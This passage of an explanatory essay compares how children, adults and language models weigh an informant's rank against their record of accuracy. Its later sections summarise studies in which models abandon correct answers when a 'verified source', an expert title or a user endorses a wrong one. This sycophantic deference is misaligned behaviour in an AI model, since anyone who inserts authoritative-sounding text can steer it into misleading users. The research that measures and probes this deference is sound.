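In those experiments, both women were strangers and differed only in their records. Corriveau and Harris (*Choosing your informant*, 2009) gave 61 children a choice between a teacher they knew and one they didn't. Before either teacher had a record, children of all ages favoured the one they knew, choosing her on 68% of the questions at age three, 64% at four and 78% at five.

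The children then watched the two teachers name four familiar objects. For about half of the children, the familiar teacher named all four correctly and the other teacher named all four incorrectly. For the rest, it was the other way round. The table shows how often children accepted the familiar teacher's name for a new object before and after this.

| Age | Familiar teacher always right | Familiar teacher always wrong |
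|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% before, 61% after | 66% before, 57% after |
| 4 | 63% before, 93% after | 68% before, 52% after |
| 5 | 71% before, 88% after | 79% before, 15% after |

The 3-year-olds noticed the mistakes, in the sense that every one of them correctly named the spoon, bottle, brush and doll while the familiar teacher called the spoon a duck. They still preferred her afterwards. The 5-year-olds switched almost completely to the stranger.

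The four-year-olds' individual scores, which averaged 52%, had a standard deviation of 0.24, almost exactly what you would get if each child had tossed a coin on each of the four trials. If half of the children had always sided with their teacher and half had always followed the record, the standard deviation would have been about 0.5. For these eleven children, the teacher's familiarity and the record seem to have roughly cancelled out.

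Children's memories of who had been accurate also changed. When the familiar teacher had been wrong, 3-year-olds were right 67% of the time when asked straight after the film who had been good at naming objects, but only 27% of the time a few minutes later, after they had heard about the new objects. The 4-year-olds fell from 75% to 54%, while the 5-year-olds stayed at 90% or above. Corriveau and Harris suggest that children misremembered what didn't fit their existing view of their teacher. If so, at least for 3-year-olds, a source's standing can distort their memory of the track record they are supposed to weigh against it.

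The forgetting affects how to interpret the age difference. The paper reports that older children still relied more on accuracy after adjusting for how well each child had identified the accurate teacher. But the adjustment used the first set of answers, from before the forgetting showed up. The younger children may have forgotten part of the record by the time they needed it, rather than remembering it and giving it too little weight.

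Some children also made excuses for the teacher they knew. When a teacher got a name wrong, the experimenter asked whether she didn't know it or was just pretending. Between 50% and 60% of each age group said the familiar teacher didn't know, compared with 70% to 80% for the stranger. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The rates in the table come from groups of only ten or eleven children. The 5-year-olds also came from a different town and a different kind of school, where the "unfamiliar" teacher worked in another classroom in the same building. Because both women were teachers, and neither had more authority than the other to say what a sprinkler head is called, the experiment compares accuracy with familiarity rather than authority.

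### Adults, accents and confidence

Jaswal and Neely (2006), in *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, tested something closer to a difference in rank. Fifty-eight 3- and 4-year-olds watched a film of a girl introduced as "just your age" and a woman introduced as "a grown-up, just like your mom". Each speaker named a shoe, an aeroplane, a cup and a telephone. For one group of children, both speakers were right but used different words, such as "shoe" and "sneaker". For the other groups, only the woman was right, only the girl was right, or neither was. Both speakers then gave invented names to four unfamiliar objects, including a paint roller.

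When the woman and the girl had both been right, children preferred the woman's names (0.59 standard deviations from chance). They preferred her names more strongly when only she had been right (1.36). When only the girl had been right, they preferred the girl's names almost as strongly (1.21). When neither had a good record, children had no clear preference, and 4 of the 15 kept insisting that neither name was right.

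Children preferred the adult when both speakers had equal records, but four mistakes were enough to outweigh the adult's status. The inspector's title worked the same way in the imaginary starting cases. Jaswal and Neely found no difference between 3- and 4-year-olds, which is surprising given the study of familiar teachers. One possible reason is that the experimenter asked children whether either speaker had "said something wrong" and corrected the children if necessary, which may have made the records much clearer to the younger ones.

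Some apparent deference to adults may be respect for rules that adults usually state. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up items for a tea party. The children chose the items they preferred, and then an adult or another child endorsed different ones. Children gave up their own choices more often when the speaker presented the alternatives as conventional than when the speaker expressed a preference for them, whether the speaker was an adult or a child. Since words are conventions too, a child who accepts an adult's name for something may be deferring to the convention more than to the adult.

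As with familiarity, older children put accuracy ahead of accent. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) had children listen to a native speaker and a foreign-accented speaker name familiar objects, then choose between them. The 4- and 5-year-olds accepted the more accurate speaker's names whatever her accent, but the 3-year-olds didn't. In a second experiment with 72 children, 4-year-olds again accepted the more accurate speaker's names whatever her accent, even when she was right only three times in four and the other speaker was right once.

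Officials often sound sure of themselves. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) tested how far confidence can make up for a bad record. Half of the 96 four- and five-year-olds first watched two women talk about familiar animals. One was always right but hesitant, shrugging and adding "I guess" when she said that whales live in the water. The other was always wrong but said things like "Oh, I know!" before claiming that whales live in the ground. The two women then made conflicting claims about unfamiliar animals, each in the same manner as before. The other half of the children saw only these later claims.

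Children who had no record to go on sided with the confident woman 59% of the time, while those who had seen her get things wrong sided with her 41% of the time. Both figures differ slightly from chance. Age made no difference in the first group, but in the second, older children were less likely to trust her, by about 2 percentage points for each extra month of age. The younger half of the second group sided with her 49% of the time and the older half 32%.

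Only 35 of the 48 children who had seen the records could say afterwards which woman had been right. The age trend remained without the other 13, and was if anything stronger, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain it. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues consider two other explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Younger children may not realise that a record is better evidence than a confident manner, or they may realise it and still find confidence hard to ignore.

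Children also liked some answers more than others. Their choices depended at least as much on which set of animal facts the confident woman gave as on whether they had seen her record. The researchers had balanced the two sets across children, so this doesn't undermine the comparison, but it suggests that the speakers' records were far from the only influence on what the children chose.

### Power without a record

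Bernard, Castelain and colleagues (2016) studied dominance in *The Boss is Always Right*. Dominance is closer to authority, in the sense of a right to decide, than a familiar face or a confident manner is. In one experiment, 3- to 5-year-olds saw one character repeatedly beat another in physical contests. In a second, one character repeatedly imposed her goals on the other. When the two characters then gave conflicting testimony, children in both experiments showed a statistically significant tendency to believe the dominant one.

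The character who imposes her goals resembles an official with practical authority, except that nobody appointed her. Neither character had a record of right or wrong answers, so the experiments show that power can influence children's beliefs when they have little other information. The experiments didn't test what happens when a more accurate subordinate disagrees.

Fonn, Zahl and Thomsen (2021), in *The boss is not always right*, found no preference for a dominant character's word among 249 Norwegian children aged three to six. Across their studies, the children accepted it an estimated 48% of the time. With that many children, a result so close to 50% makes a strong preference in either direction unlikely.

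One possible explanation is that Norway is unusually egalitarian, so its children didn't show the trust in dominant characters that earlier research had found among preschoolers in France and Kaqchikel Maya preschoolers in Guatemala. Norwegian children might also share the preference but know they shouldn't show it. Fonn and colleagues tried to control for this by varying whether the children answered anonymously. A cultural explanation would also have to account for why Norway differs from both France and Guatemala, since those two places gave similar results despite being very different from each other.

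The difference could also come from the methods. The Norwegian studies used scenes known to lead infants to infer dominance, while Bernard and colleagues showed repeated contests and one character repeatedly imposing its goals. Children of four or five might draw different conclusions from these scenes. Because the studies differed in both country and scenes, their results can't show which mattered. Showing both sets of scenes to children in both countries would help. Margoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from the wider research that children notice differences in power but do not always favour the powerful when deciding whom to learn from. That seems right, so 3-year-olds' loyalty to a teacher they know is probably not just respect for whoever is in charge.

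### When children can see for themselves

In the standard experiment, children can't check the new names. But sometimes children have seen what happened, which is better evidence than anyone's word. A 2026 preprint by Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, reports a test of this kind with 118 three-year-olds and a machine that played music when somebody put the right block on it.

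A woman recommended one of two blocks to each child, saying that it almost always worked and the other almost never did. She said either that she knew this from experience or that she was only guessing, and then left the room. Children who chose before seeing the blocks tried picked the recommended one 85% of the time. The other children first watched an assistant try both blocks. When the recommended block failed all six times and the other worked every time, only 15% of children picked the recommended one. When the recommended block worked on two tries out of six and the other on two out of three, 22.5% did.

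The woman then came back with two new blocks and said she knew which was better. The 3-year-olds who had just seen her proved wrong had believed what they saw about the first pair, but they still followed her advice on the second about 80% of the time. That rate was not clearly different from the rate among children who had never seen her make a mistake.

Other studies that Gelpí and colleagues review found that 3-year-olds often accept what somebody tells them over what they have seen, while 4- and 5-year-olds tend to trust their own observations. The 3-year-olds in the machine experiment did better, perhaps because they watched several demonstrations or because the woman they would have had to contradict was out of the room.

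A source's access to the facts can also outweigh its record. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 5-year-olds wanted to know what was in a box. One informant had been accurate before but hadn't looked inside, and the other had been inaccurate but had looked. The children believed the one who had looked. This seems sensible, because being good at naming familiar objects doesn't help an informant know what is in a closed box.

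Children also treat admitting ignorance differently from being wrong. In Kushnir and Koenig (2017), *What I don't know won't hurt you*, children accepted new claims from speakers who had earlier said they didn't know the names of familiar objects. Gelpí and colleagues report that 4-year-olds in those experiments did not accept new claims from a speaker who had been confidently wrong. This is compatible with Koenig and Harris's finding that children preferred a knowledgeable speaker to an ignorant one, since someone who admits not knowing the word for a shoe is a worse source than someone who knows it, but may still be worth listening to about something else.

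It is less clear that preschoolers can use this distinction when both people have been wrong. Gelpí and colleagues had two women recommend the same bad block to Canadian 4-year-olds, one claiming to know and the other saying she was guessing. When the women later disagreed about new blocks and both sounded certain, the children's choices were close to chance. Adults in a similar task favoured the woman who had admitted to guessing.

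### How firm the age trend is

In most experiments that set a source's record of accuracy against another cue, children rely more on the record as they get older. When the other cue is a familiar face or a native accent, 3-year-olds largely ignore the record, 4-year-olds start to consider it, and 5-year-olds usually follow it. When the other cue is a confident manner, children give the record more weight between ages four and six. Jaswal and Neely's study, in which the sources were a child and an adult, is an exception because the 3-year-olds already followed the record.

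How well 3-year-olds track accuracy also depends on small details of the task. In Koenig and Harris's study, 3-year-olds showed no preference between two speakers after seeing one name three objects correctly and the other name three wrongly. Pasquini and colleagues added a fourth object, kept the speakers in the same places and referred to them by the colours of their shirts, and 3-year-olds then preferred the accurate one. So 3-year-olds can track accuracy when the records are simple and easy to follow and nothing else is competing for their trust.

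Gelpí and colleagues provide the most detailed test, using a mathematical model of a learner who combines what people say with what the machine does. The full model includes two facts about each informant. *General knowledge* links her claims, so a mistake about one block makes her less believable about others. Without it, the learner would treat each mistake as isolated. *Self-knowledge* is whether her confidence matches what she knows. The researchers compared the full model with versions missing one or both facts to see which best predicted people's choices.

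The full model fitted the adults' data best. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of machine, the data from 4-year-olds best fitted a version with general knowledge but no self-knowledge. This means the children tracked whether people were right, but not whether those people's confidence was justified. After a penalty for complexity, that version explained the 4-year-olds' data about 11 times as well as one with neither feature. For 3-year-olds the ratio was only about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. So far, these results support the idea that tracking accuracy develops between ages three and four.

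But in the newer experiment with Canadian 4-year-olds, the version with neither feature did best, by a ratio of at least 40. Taken at face value, this means that 4-year-olds weren't tracking accuracy either. Gelpí and colleagues call the result unexpected and suggest that the models made such similar predictions for this task that the comparison favored the simplest one. That is plausible, particularly since they reused the models' settings from the earlier experiment instead of fitting them again. Even so, the model comparison supports the age trend in only one of the two data sets. The stronger evidence is still the large differences in choices, such as the drop from 79% to 15% among 5-year-olds whose teacher had been wrong.

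According to the preprint, which cites a 2020 paper by Tong and colleagues, the weight children give to different cues varies considerably with age. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues reviewed studies that compared an informant's age with other cues. They found that accuracy, expertise or having seen the answer usually outweighs children's preference for older people, but not in every study.

### How far this carries over to real authorities

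None of the informants in these experiments had the job of deciding what things were called. The familiar teacher came closest, but the other informant was a teacher too. The results are therefore some evidence of how children weigh an informant's track record against familiarity, age, confidence or power, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if an appointed judge disagreed with a better-informed onlooker. They also don't show whether a 5-year-old can think a referee's call was wrong and still accept that it stands.

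The records are also unusually short and lopsided. Four answers would normally leave a lot of doubt about how accurate someone is, but a woman who misnames four everyday objects in a row, calling a spoon a duck and a bottle an apple, is behaving so strangely that a child might suspect she is joking or lying. But in work by Ronfard and Lane (2019) that Gelpí and colleagues summarise, children who correctly rejected the advice of someone who kept misleading them in a game about finding stickers often thought the person was not very smart, while adults suspected deliberate deception.

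Real sources usually differ by much less. Pasquini and colleagues tested only one contrast in which both women were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. One woman gave three right answers and the other gave one, and the 4-year-olds' preference for the more accurate woman dropped to 62%. The inspector and the checker at the second plant are much closer together, at 82% and 91%. A 5-year-old who turns away from a teacher with no right answers might not notice a difference of nine percentage points.

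Most of the evidence comes from word learning. Someone who misnames a shoe might not speak the language properly, so children could reasonably expect them to get other words wrong. A mistake about how a new machine works may seem much less revealing. Gelpí and colleagues give this as one reason their 3-year-olds forgave the woman so quickly.

In everyday life, as Ronfard and Lane point out, children also rarely have to choose between two people making rival claims. They more often hear from one person, whom they may have known for a long time. In an earlier paper, Ronfard and Lane (2016) report that the few studies tracking children's trust in a single informant found that 3- and 4-year-olds tend to keep believing someone who has been inaccurate. A 3-year-old who can pick the more accurate of two women in a film may therefore still believe an adult who has been wrong before, when nobody is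 there to disagree.

Outside the laboratory, children can also check claims themselves. The preprint cites a 2024 study by Orticio and colleagues in which 4- to 7-year-olds who had encountered detectable falsehoods checked new claims more before accepting them. The Society for Research in Child Development summarises research in which children heard surprising claims from adults. Six- and seven-year-olds were more likely than younger children to suggest a test that suited the claim, such as touching both a rock and a sponge when testing the claim meant comparing them. Older children were also more likely to say that the point of exploring was to learn whether the adult was right.

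## How adults and language models respond to rank and record

The children in those experiments had to side with one informant or the other, but an adult taking advice can go part of the way. Psychologists measure how far with a *judge-advisor experiment*. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moved:

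weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager at the second plant guesses that a batch contains 20 cracked brackets. The checker says 40, and the manager settles on 26. The manager's estimate rose by 6 out of a possible 20, so the checker's figure received a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the manager had ignored the checker and 1 if the manager had adopted her figure.

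If both people's errors are independent, equally large, and as likely to be too high as too low, the average of the two estimates is the best answer, so the right weight is 0.5. If the manager's errors are typically twice as large as the checker's, the right weight is 0.8, because each estimate should count in inverse proportion to its squared error. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people typically moved only 20% to 30% of the way. The manager's 0.3 would therefore be normal, and too low even if the checker were no better than the manager. (An average of 0.3 doesn't mean that everyone moves 30% of the way. Seven people who ignore the advice and three who adopt it completely also average 0.3.)

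### How advisers gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how people learn which advisers to listen to. Participants estimated the dates of historical events with the help of advice. Four studies measured how much weight participants gave the advice, and a fifth measured how much they would pay for it. Participants gave the advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of the advisers quickly but revised them unevenly, which suggested that a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

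Someone who only counted right and wrong answers would lower their estimate of a perfect adviser after one mistake as much as they would raise their estimate of an always-wrong adviser after one right answer, if the two had equally long records. With a uniform prior, an adviser with eight right answers out of eight has an estimated accuracy of 90%, and one mistake lowers it by about 8 percentage points. An adviser with none right out of eight starts at 10%, and one right answer raises it by the same amount. But the uneven revision may be sensible for dates, because a bad miss can be stronger evidence than a near hit. A poor adviser will sometimes land near the right year by luck, while a good one should rarely miss by a century.

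In *Evaluating Expert Advice in Forecasting*, Önkal and colleagues (2017) compared the effects of an adviser's record and status. They called credibility based on the accuracy of past forecasts *experienced credibility*, and credibility based on status *presumed credibility*. In four experiments, they measured how much weight people gave each kind of adviser compared with a control group. People gave more weight to advisers with a good record and less to those with low status. A bad record didn't reduce the weight, and high status didn't increase it. When an adviser had both a status and a record, low status tended to cancel the benefit of a good record, but the record did matter for advisers with high status.

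If the manager at the first factory listens only to people with enough rank, the technician's record of being right in 31 of 40 disagreements may not help her much.

Bad records damaged advisers' reputations in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies but did not reduce the weight people gave to advice in Önkal's. One difference is that Yaniv and Kleinberger looked at how people revise their view of an adviser, while Önkal and colleagues compared people with a control group. People who already give an unknown adviser little weight can't give a bad one much less. But this can't fully explain the conflicting results, because low status did reduce the weight.

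### Human experts and better algorithms

An algorithm can have an excellent record but no formal authority. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose to tie their pay to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a less accurate human, often themselves. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

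Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then received advice. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from other people. The average weight of advice, meaning how far participants moved from their first guess toward the advice as a fraction of the gap, was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people.

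These findings are compatible if people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, since they would then trust an algorithm more at first and lose that trust faster when it made a mistake. But in an earlier study by Önkal and colleagues (2009), participants gave a stock-price forecast more weight when they thought it came from a human expert rather than a statistical method, though they hadn't seen either make a mistake. The human's rank may explain the difference, because Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary people and Önkal and colleagues compared it with an expert.

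More recent studies suggest that people still make poor use of a better source. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose, and half of the doctors could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have dismissed good advice, or they may have asked worse questions than the researchers who wrote the prompts for the solo test.

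Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations tended to gain accuracy where the people were better than the AI and lose it where the AI was better. Either rejecting the AI's answers too often or following them in the wrong cases would produce such losses.

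### A "verified source" against a correct answer

Researchers can give a language model the same claim and change only the source they credit. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions in three versions. The first named no source. The second added a note attributing the right answer to a "verified source", and the third used the same note with a wrong answer. Among the questions a model answered correctly in the first version, they counted how often it switched to the wrong answer in the third.

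Seven of the eight models switched on between 45% (GPT-5.4) and 88% (Grok-4.20) of these questions. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, switched on 0.6%. Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real difference between models, since the other seven switched in response to the same wording. But they could extract a usable answer from only about 77% of Gemini's replies, compared with more than 90% for every other model, so the 0.6% figure leaves out many of its replies.

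The wording of the note also mattered. All five models with publicly available weights switched answers least often after a tentative suggestion of the same wrong answer and most often after the "verified" note.

Developers already try to train models out of *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users whether or not they are right. To compare deference to sources with deference to users, Kumar and Chopra replaced the source's note with a user who says "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer. The source's note raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the note raised the rate by 79.6 points and the claim raised it by 0.8. The gap was much smaller in some of the open models, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since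 "verified" expresses more confidence than "pretty sure".

Kumar and Chopra therefore also looked for a difference inside the models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Kumar and Chopra averaged these lists over prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer and subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction, *v*. Without changing the prompt, they could then remove the part of any list *h* that lies along *v* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. They found a direction for user endorsements in the same way. The table shows, in percentage points, how much removing each direction changed the rate at which three models went along with the wrong answer.

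| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mostly affected deference to sources, and removing the user direction mostly affected agreement with users. The two were only partly separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. Kumar and Chopra drew no conclusion about OLMo-2, because removing a direction for its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. They did not run this comparison on Gemma-4, which didn't respond reliably to such changes.

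They also tried a gentler change in the same three models. At the words of the endorsement, they altered only the internal signal that distinguishes a source from a user. Making a source look more like a user removed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference.

The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical. Kumar and Chopra suggest that each direction mostly represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and only to a small extent who endorsed it. This is their interpretation, and their experiments don't isolate it. Still, the results are good evidence that a model trained not to defer to users may still defer to a document that describes itself as verified.

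### What Bayes' rule prescribes for a hint

Switching to a verified source's answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Real verification would be good evidence, and the models couldn't know that the researchers had made up the note. To say that a model trusts a source too much, we need to know how much trust the source deserves.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, made that comparison by stating the source's accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions with four options and told the model that an independent predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Then they told the model which option the predictor had chosen.

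If the option is right, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If it's wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds of the option by the ratio of these two numbers, which adds the following to its log-odds:

shift = log(3*r*/(1 − *r*))

A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so the shift is zero and the model should ignore the predictor. Below 25%, the shift is negative because the predictor's choice of an option is evidence against that option. At 0%, the model should rule out the option the predictor chose.

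Guo and colleagues let each model reason before answering and sampled 200 answers per question for each stated accuracy. They estimated the shift from the change in how often the model chose the hinted option.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rule it out | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
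| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Qwen and Gemma both chose an option more often when a predictor had picked it, whatever accuracy the prompt gave for the predictor. Without the predictor's hint, each model chose that option 49% of the time. When the prompt described the predictor as no better than chance, Qwen chose its option 85% of the time and Gemma 72%. When the prompt said the predictor was never right, Qwen still chose its option 79% of the time and Gemma 73%.

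The models' errors differ at the high-accuracy end of the table. Qwen gave a 95% predictor almost exactly the right weight but gave bad predictors nearly as much. Gemma hardly used the stated accuracy, so it trusted bad predictors too much and good ones too little. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the correct shift rises by 5.89, but Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

The same models could move away from an option when they didn't have to infer that the hint counted against it. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, the average shift was −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. The models also distinguished between sources to some extent. In Qwen, a hint from a professor shifted the log-odds by 3.86, one from the user's dog by 2.40, and one from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" by 0.44. Even the malicious actor's hint moved Qwen toward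 the option, although a hint from someone trying to mislead you should move you away from it.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this behaviour. If developers reward a model by *R* for choosing the hinted answer and penalise it with strength *β* for departing from its earlier behaviour, the model scores best by adding *R*/*β* to the hinted answer's log-odds, however good the source is. They tested this on a tiny model that had first learned to ignore an uninformative source. After they rewarded it for following hints, it followed that source too, though less than an informative one. This shows that such rewards are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they produced it in Qwen or Gemma.

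Both models are also very small, with about two billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues didn't have the resources to sample large ones as heavily. We therefore can't infer much from their results alone about the models that people would ask to settle a dispute.

### Titles and percentages in larger models

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested larger models, including two commercial ones. Each prompt included a note crediting a wrong option either to "a subject expert" or to a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the note.

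| Model | Subject expert | Right 90% of the time | Right 50% | Right 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 58.6% | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 27.3% |

Gemma relied heavily on the sources' stated accuracy and Claude relied on it to some extent, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen barely distinguished good sources from bad ones. Ignoring stated accuracy is therefore not limited to tiny models.

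The low rates for GPT-5.4 may not reflect good judgment. Most questions in this benchmark have ten options. If a source is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine, naming an option multiplies its odds against any other option by 81. Such a source would be far more accurate than GPT-5.4, which got only 46% of the questions right without a note. GPT-5.4 may have been more confident in the answers it got right, but it followed the source on fewer than one in ten of those questions, which still seems too few. On the same assumption, even the 20% source is better than chance and deserves a little weight. Ravikiran and Vohra say their results don't establish excessive deference.

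All four models switched answers more often for the unexplained title than for a stated accuracy of 90%. Across the models, attributing the wrong option to "most people who saw this question" caused switches on 12.5% of questions, compared with 41.1% for attributing it to the expert. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence causes the same switch, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

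In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In debates between copies of a model, a stated track record affected answers more than professional status did in all three models they tested. They limit this claim to the source descriptions they used, and the choice of descriptions could explain the disagreement. A title such as "subject expert" doesn't correspond to a set percentage, so whether rank outweighs record depends on which title a researcher compares with which percentage.

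One way to reduce this problem is to compare how much the answer changes when each cue goes from weak to strong. In Ravikiran and Vohra's data, raising the stated accuracy from 20% to 90% increased Gemma's switching by 57 percentage points, slightly more than the 52 points from replacing a student with an expert. Claude's switching increased less for accuracy (18 points) than for status (32 points). The wording probably exaggerates the effect of status, because the student "guessed" while the expert "chose". The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that language models prefer rank to record, or the reverse.

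The effect of rank seems more general. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, with an answer endorsed by someone at one of four levels of expertise. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if it came from a first-year medical student and by 35.6 points if from a board-certified physician. A correct endorsement from a physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points. Wrong endorsements from a physician also made the model more confident.

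Mammen and colleagues report this gradient across all their subjects, though individual results are less consistent. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18.5 points higher when a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement, and 11.4 points higher when a professor did. Adding any sentence seems to have changed its answers, and the professor's rank seems to have reduced the gain. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that models built to reason at length are no less susceptible, but they read the answer probabilities directly without letting the models write anything, so the models had no chance to reason about the suggestion before answering.

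### When a source only looks rigorous

In a real dispute, sources usually give reasons as well as answers. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) wrote imaginary workplace conversations in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of figures such as the share of customers a company keeps. They used an adapted weight of advice to measure how far a model's answer moves from the average of the other sources toward one source's estimate. If three sources average 82%, an analyst says 49% and the model answers 60%, the analyst's weight is (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67.

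In some conversations, the analyst backed the unusual estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. With a retention rate of 75%, an ordinary interval for a sample of that size would be about 3.5 points wide. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. In the conversations, where the analyst was the only dissenter, it gave the analyst an average weight of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. GPT-5.4 gave average weights of 0.48 and 0.58, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once remarked that the interval was suspiciously narrow but still gave the analyst significant weight.

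People also give too much credit to claims that look technical. Pradhan and Goley cite an experiment in which a meaningless equation made research look better to non-experts. But they note that precision stops impressing people who can see that such precision is impossible.

The researchers told the models to check the numbers and concluded that such prompts make models sceptical of everything. Their figures show a more selective effect in some models. An instruction to verify the statistics lowered the weight Opus gave to impossible statistics by 0.24 and to valid ones by only 0.05. A more detailed checklist lowered GPT-5.4's weights by 0.22 and 0.04. The same checklist made Qwen trust both kinds more, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

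### Learning a record and being told one

The experiments gave adults and language models different information, so they don't establish that adults use records while models only appear to. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants learned from experience how good an adviser was. The models usually read a single sentence about a source they had never encountered, next to a claim they couldn't check. People might also ignore a sentence saying that a predictor is right 25% of the time, and models might do better after seeing the predictor fail.

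A few studies have begun to test this. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives models fictional informants with identical records and varies whether the informants explain an event by natural or spiritual causes. It also cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who show that models can base their trust in other agents on past interactions.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat a list of outcomes and a summary of the same list as the same evidence. Some prompts showed a model 64 coin tosses one by one, and others gave only the totals. The researchers then added more tosses and used the change in the model's estimate to work out how many tosses its earlier belief was worth. The correct answer is 64 in both cases.

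Nine open models treated the belief as worth between 20 and 53 tosses when they had seen the list, and between 9 and 151 when they had seen the summary. These differences can change later estimates a lot. Suppose 48 of the first 64 tosses were heads and only 4 of the next 16 are. Someone who correctly counts the earlier tosses as 64 will estimate a 65% chance of heads. Someone who counts them as 9 will estimate 43%, and someone who counts them as 151 will estimate 70%.

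Larger models were no closer to 64, but three of the models came closer when they reasoned first and wrote out the totals. They then treated the belief as worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form, and they followed their written total even when they had miscounted. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

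Li and colleagues also told the models that a source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. Of the six models they ran themselves, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less accurate source from the start and dropped its claim when the tosses contradicted it. The same model ignored stated accuracy in Ravikiran and Vohra's test, so how a model uses a record seems to depend on the task and the wording.

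People have a related weakness. Griffin and Tversky (1992) found that confidence depends more on how strongly the evidence points one way than on how much of it there is. Someone who reasons this way would be nearly as impressed by four right answers out of five as by 164 out of 200.

### Using a person or a model as an arbiter

Suppose the manager at the second plant can't decide about a bracket and asks a colleague or a language model to choose between the inspector and the checker. If the arbiter sees that one of them is "the plant's official inspector", that title may count for more or less than it should, and the manager won't be able to tell by how much. It would be better to give the arbiter the evidence without names or titles and ask how likely a crack is. The manager can then use the log-odds rule to add the two people's records, rather than describe them to the arbiter, because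 a description could have almost any effect on a model's answer.

A human arbiter who has already made an estimate is likely to give both sources too little weight. The manager should therefore record the arbiter's estimate and combine it with the sources' estimates by calculation, instead of asking the arbiter to revise it.

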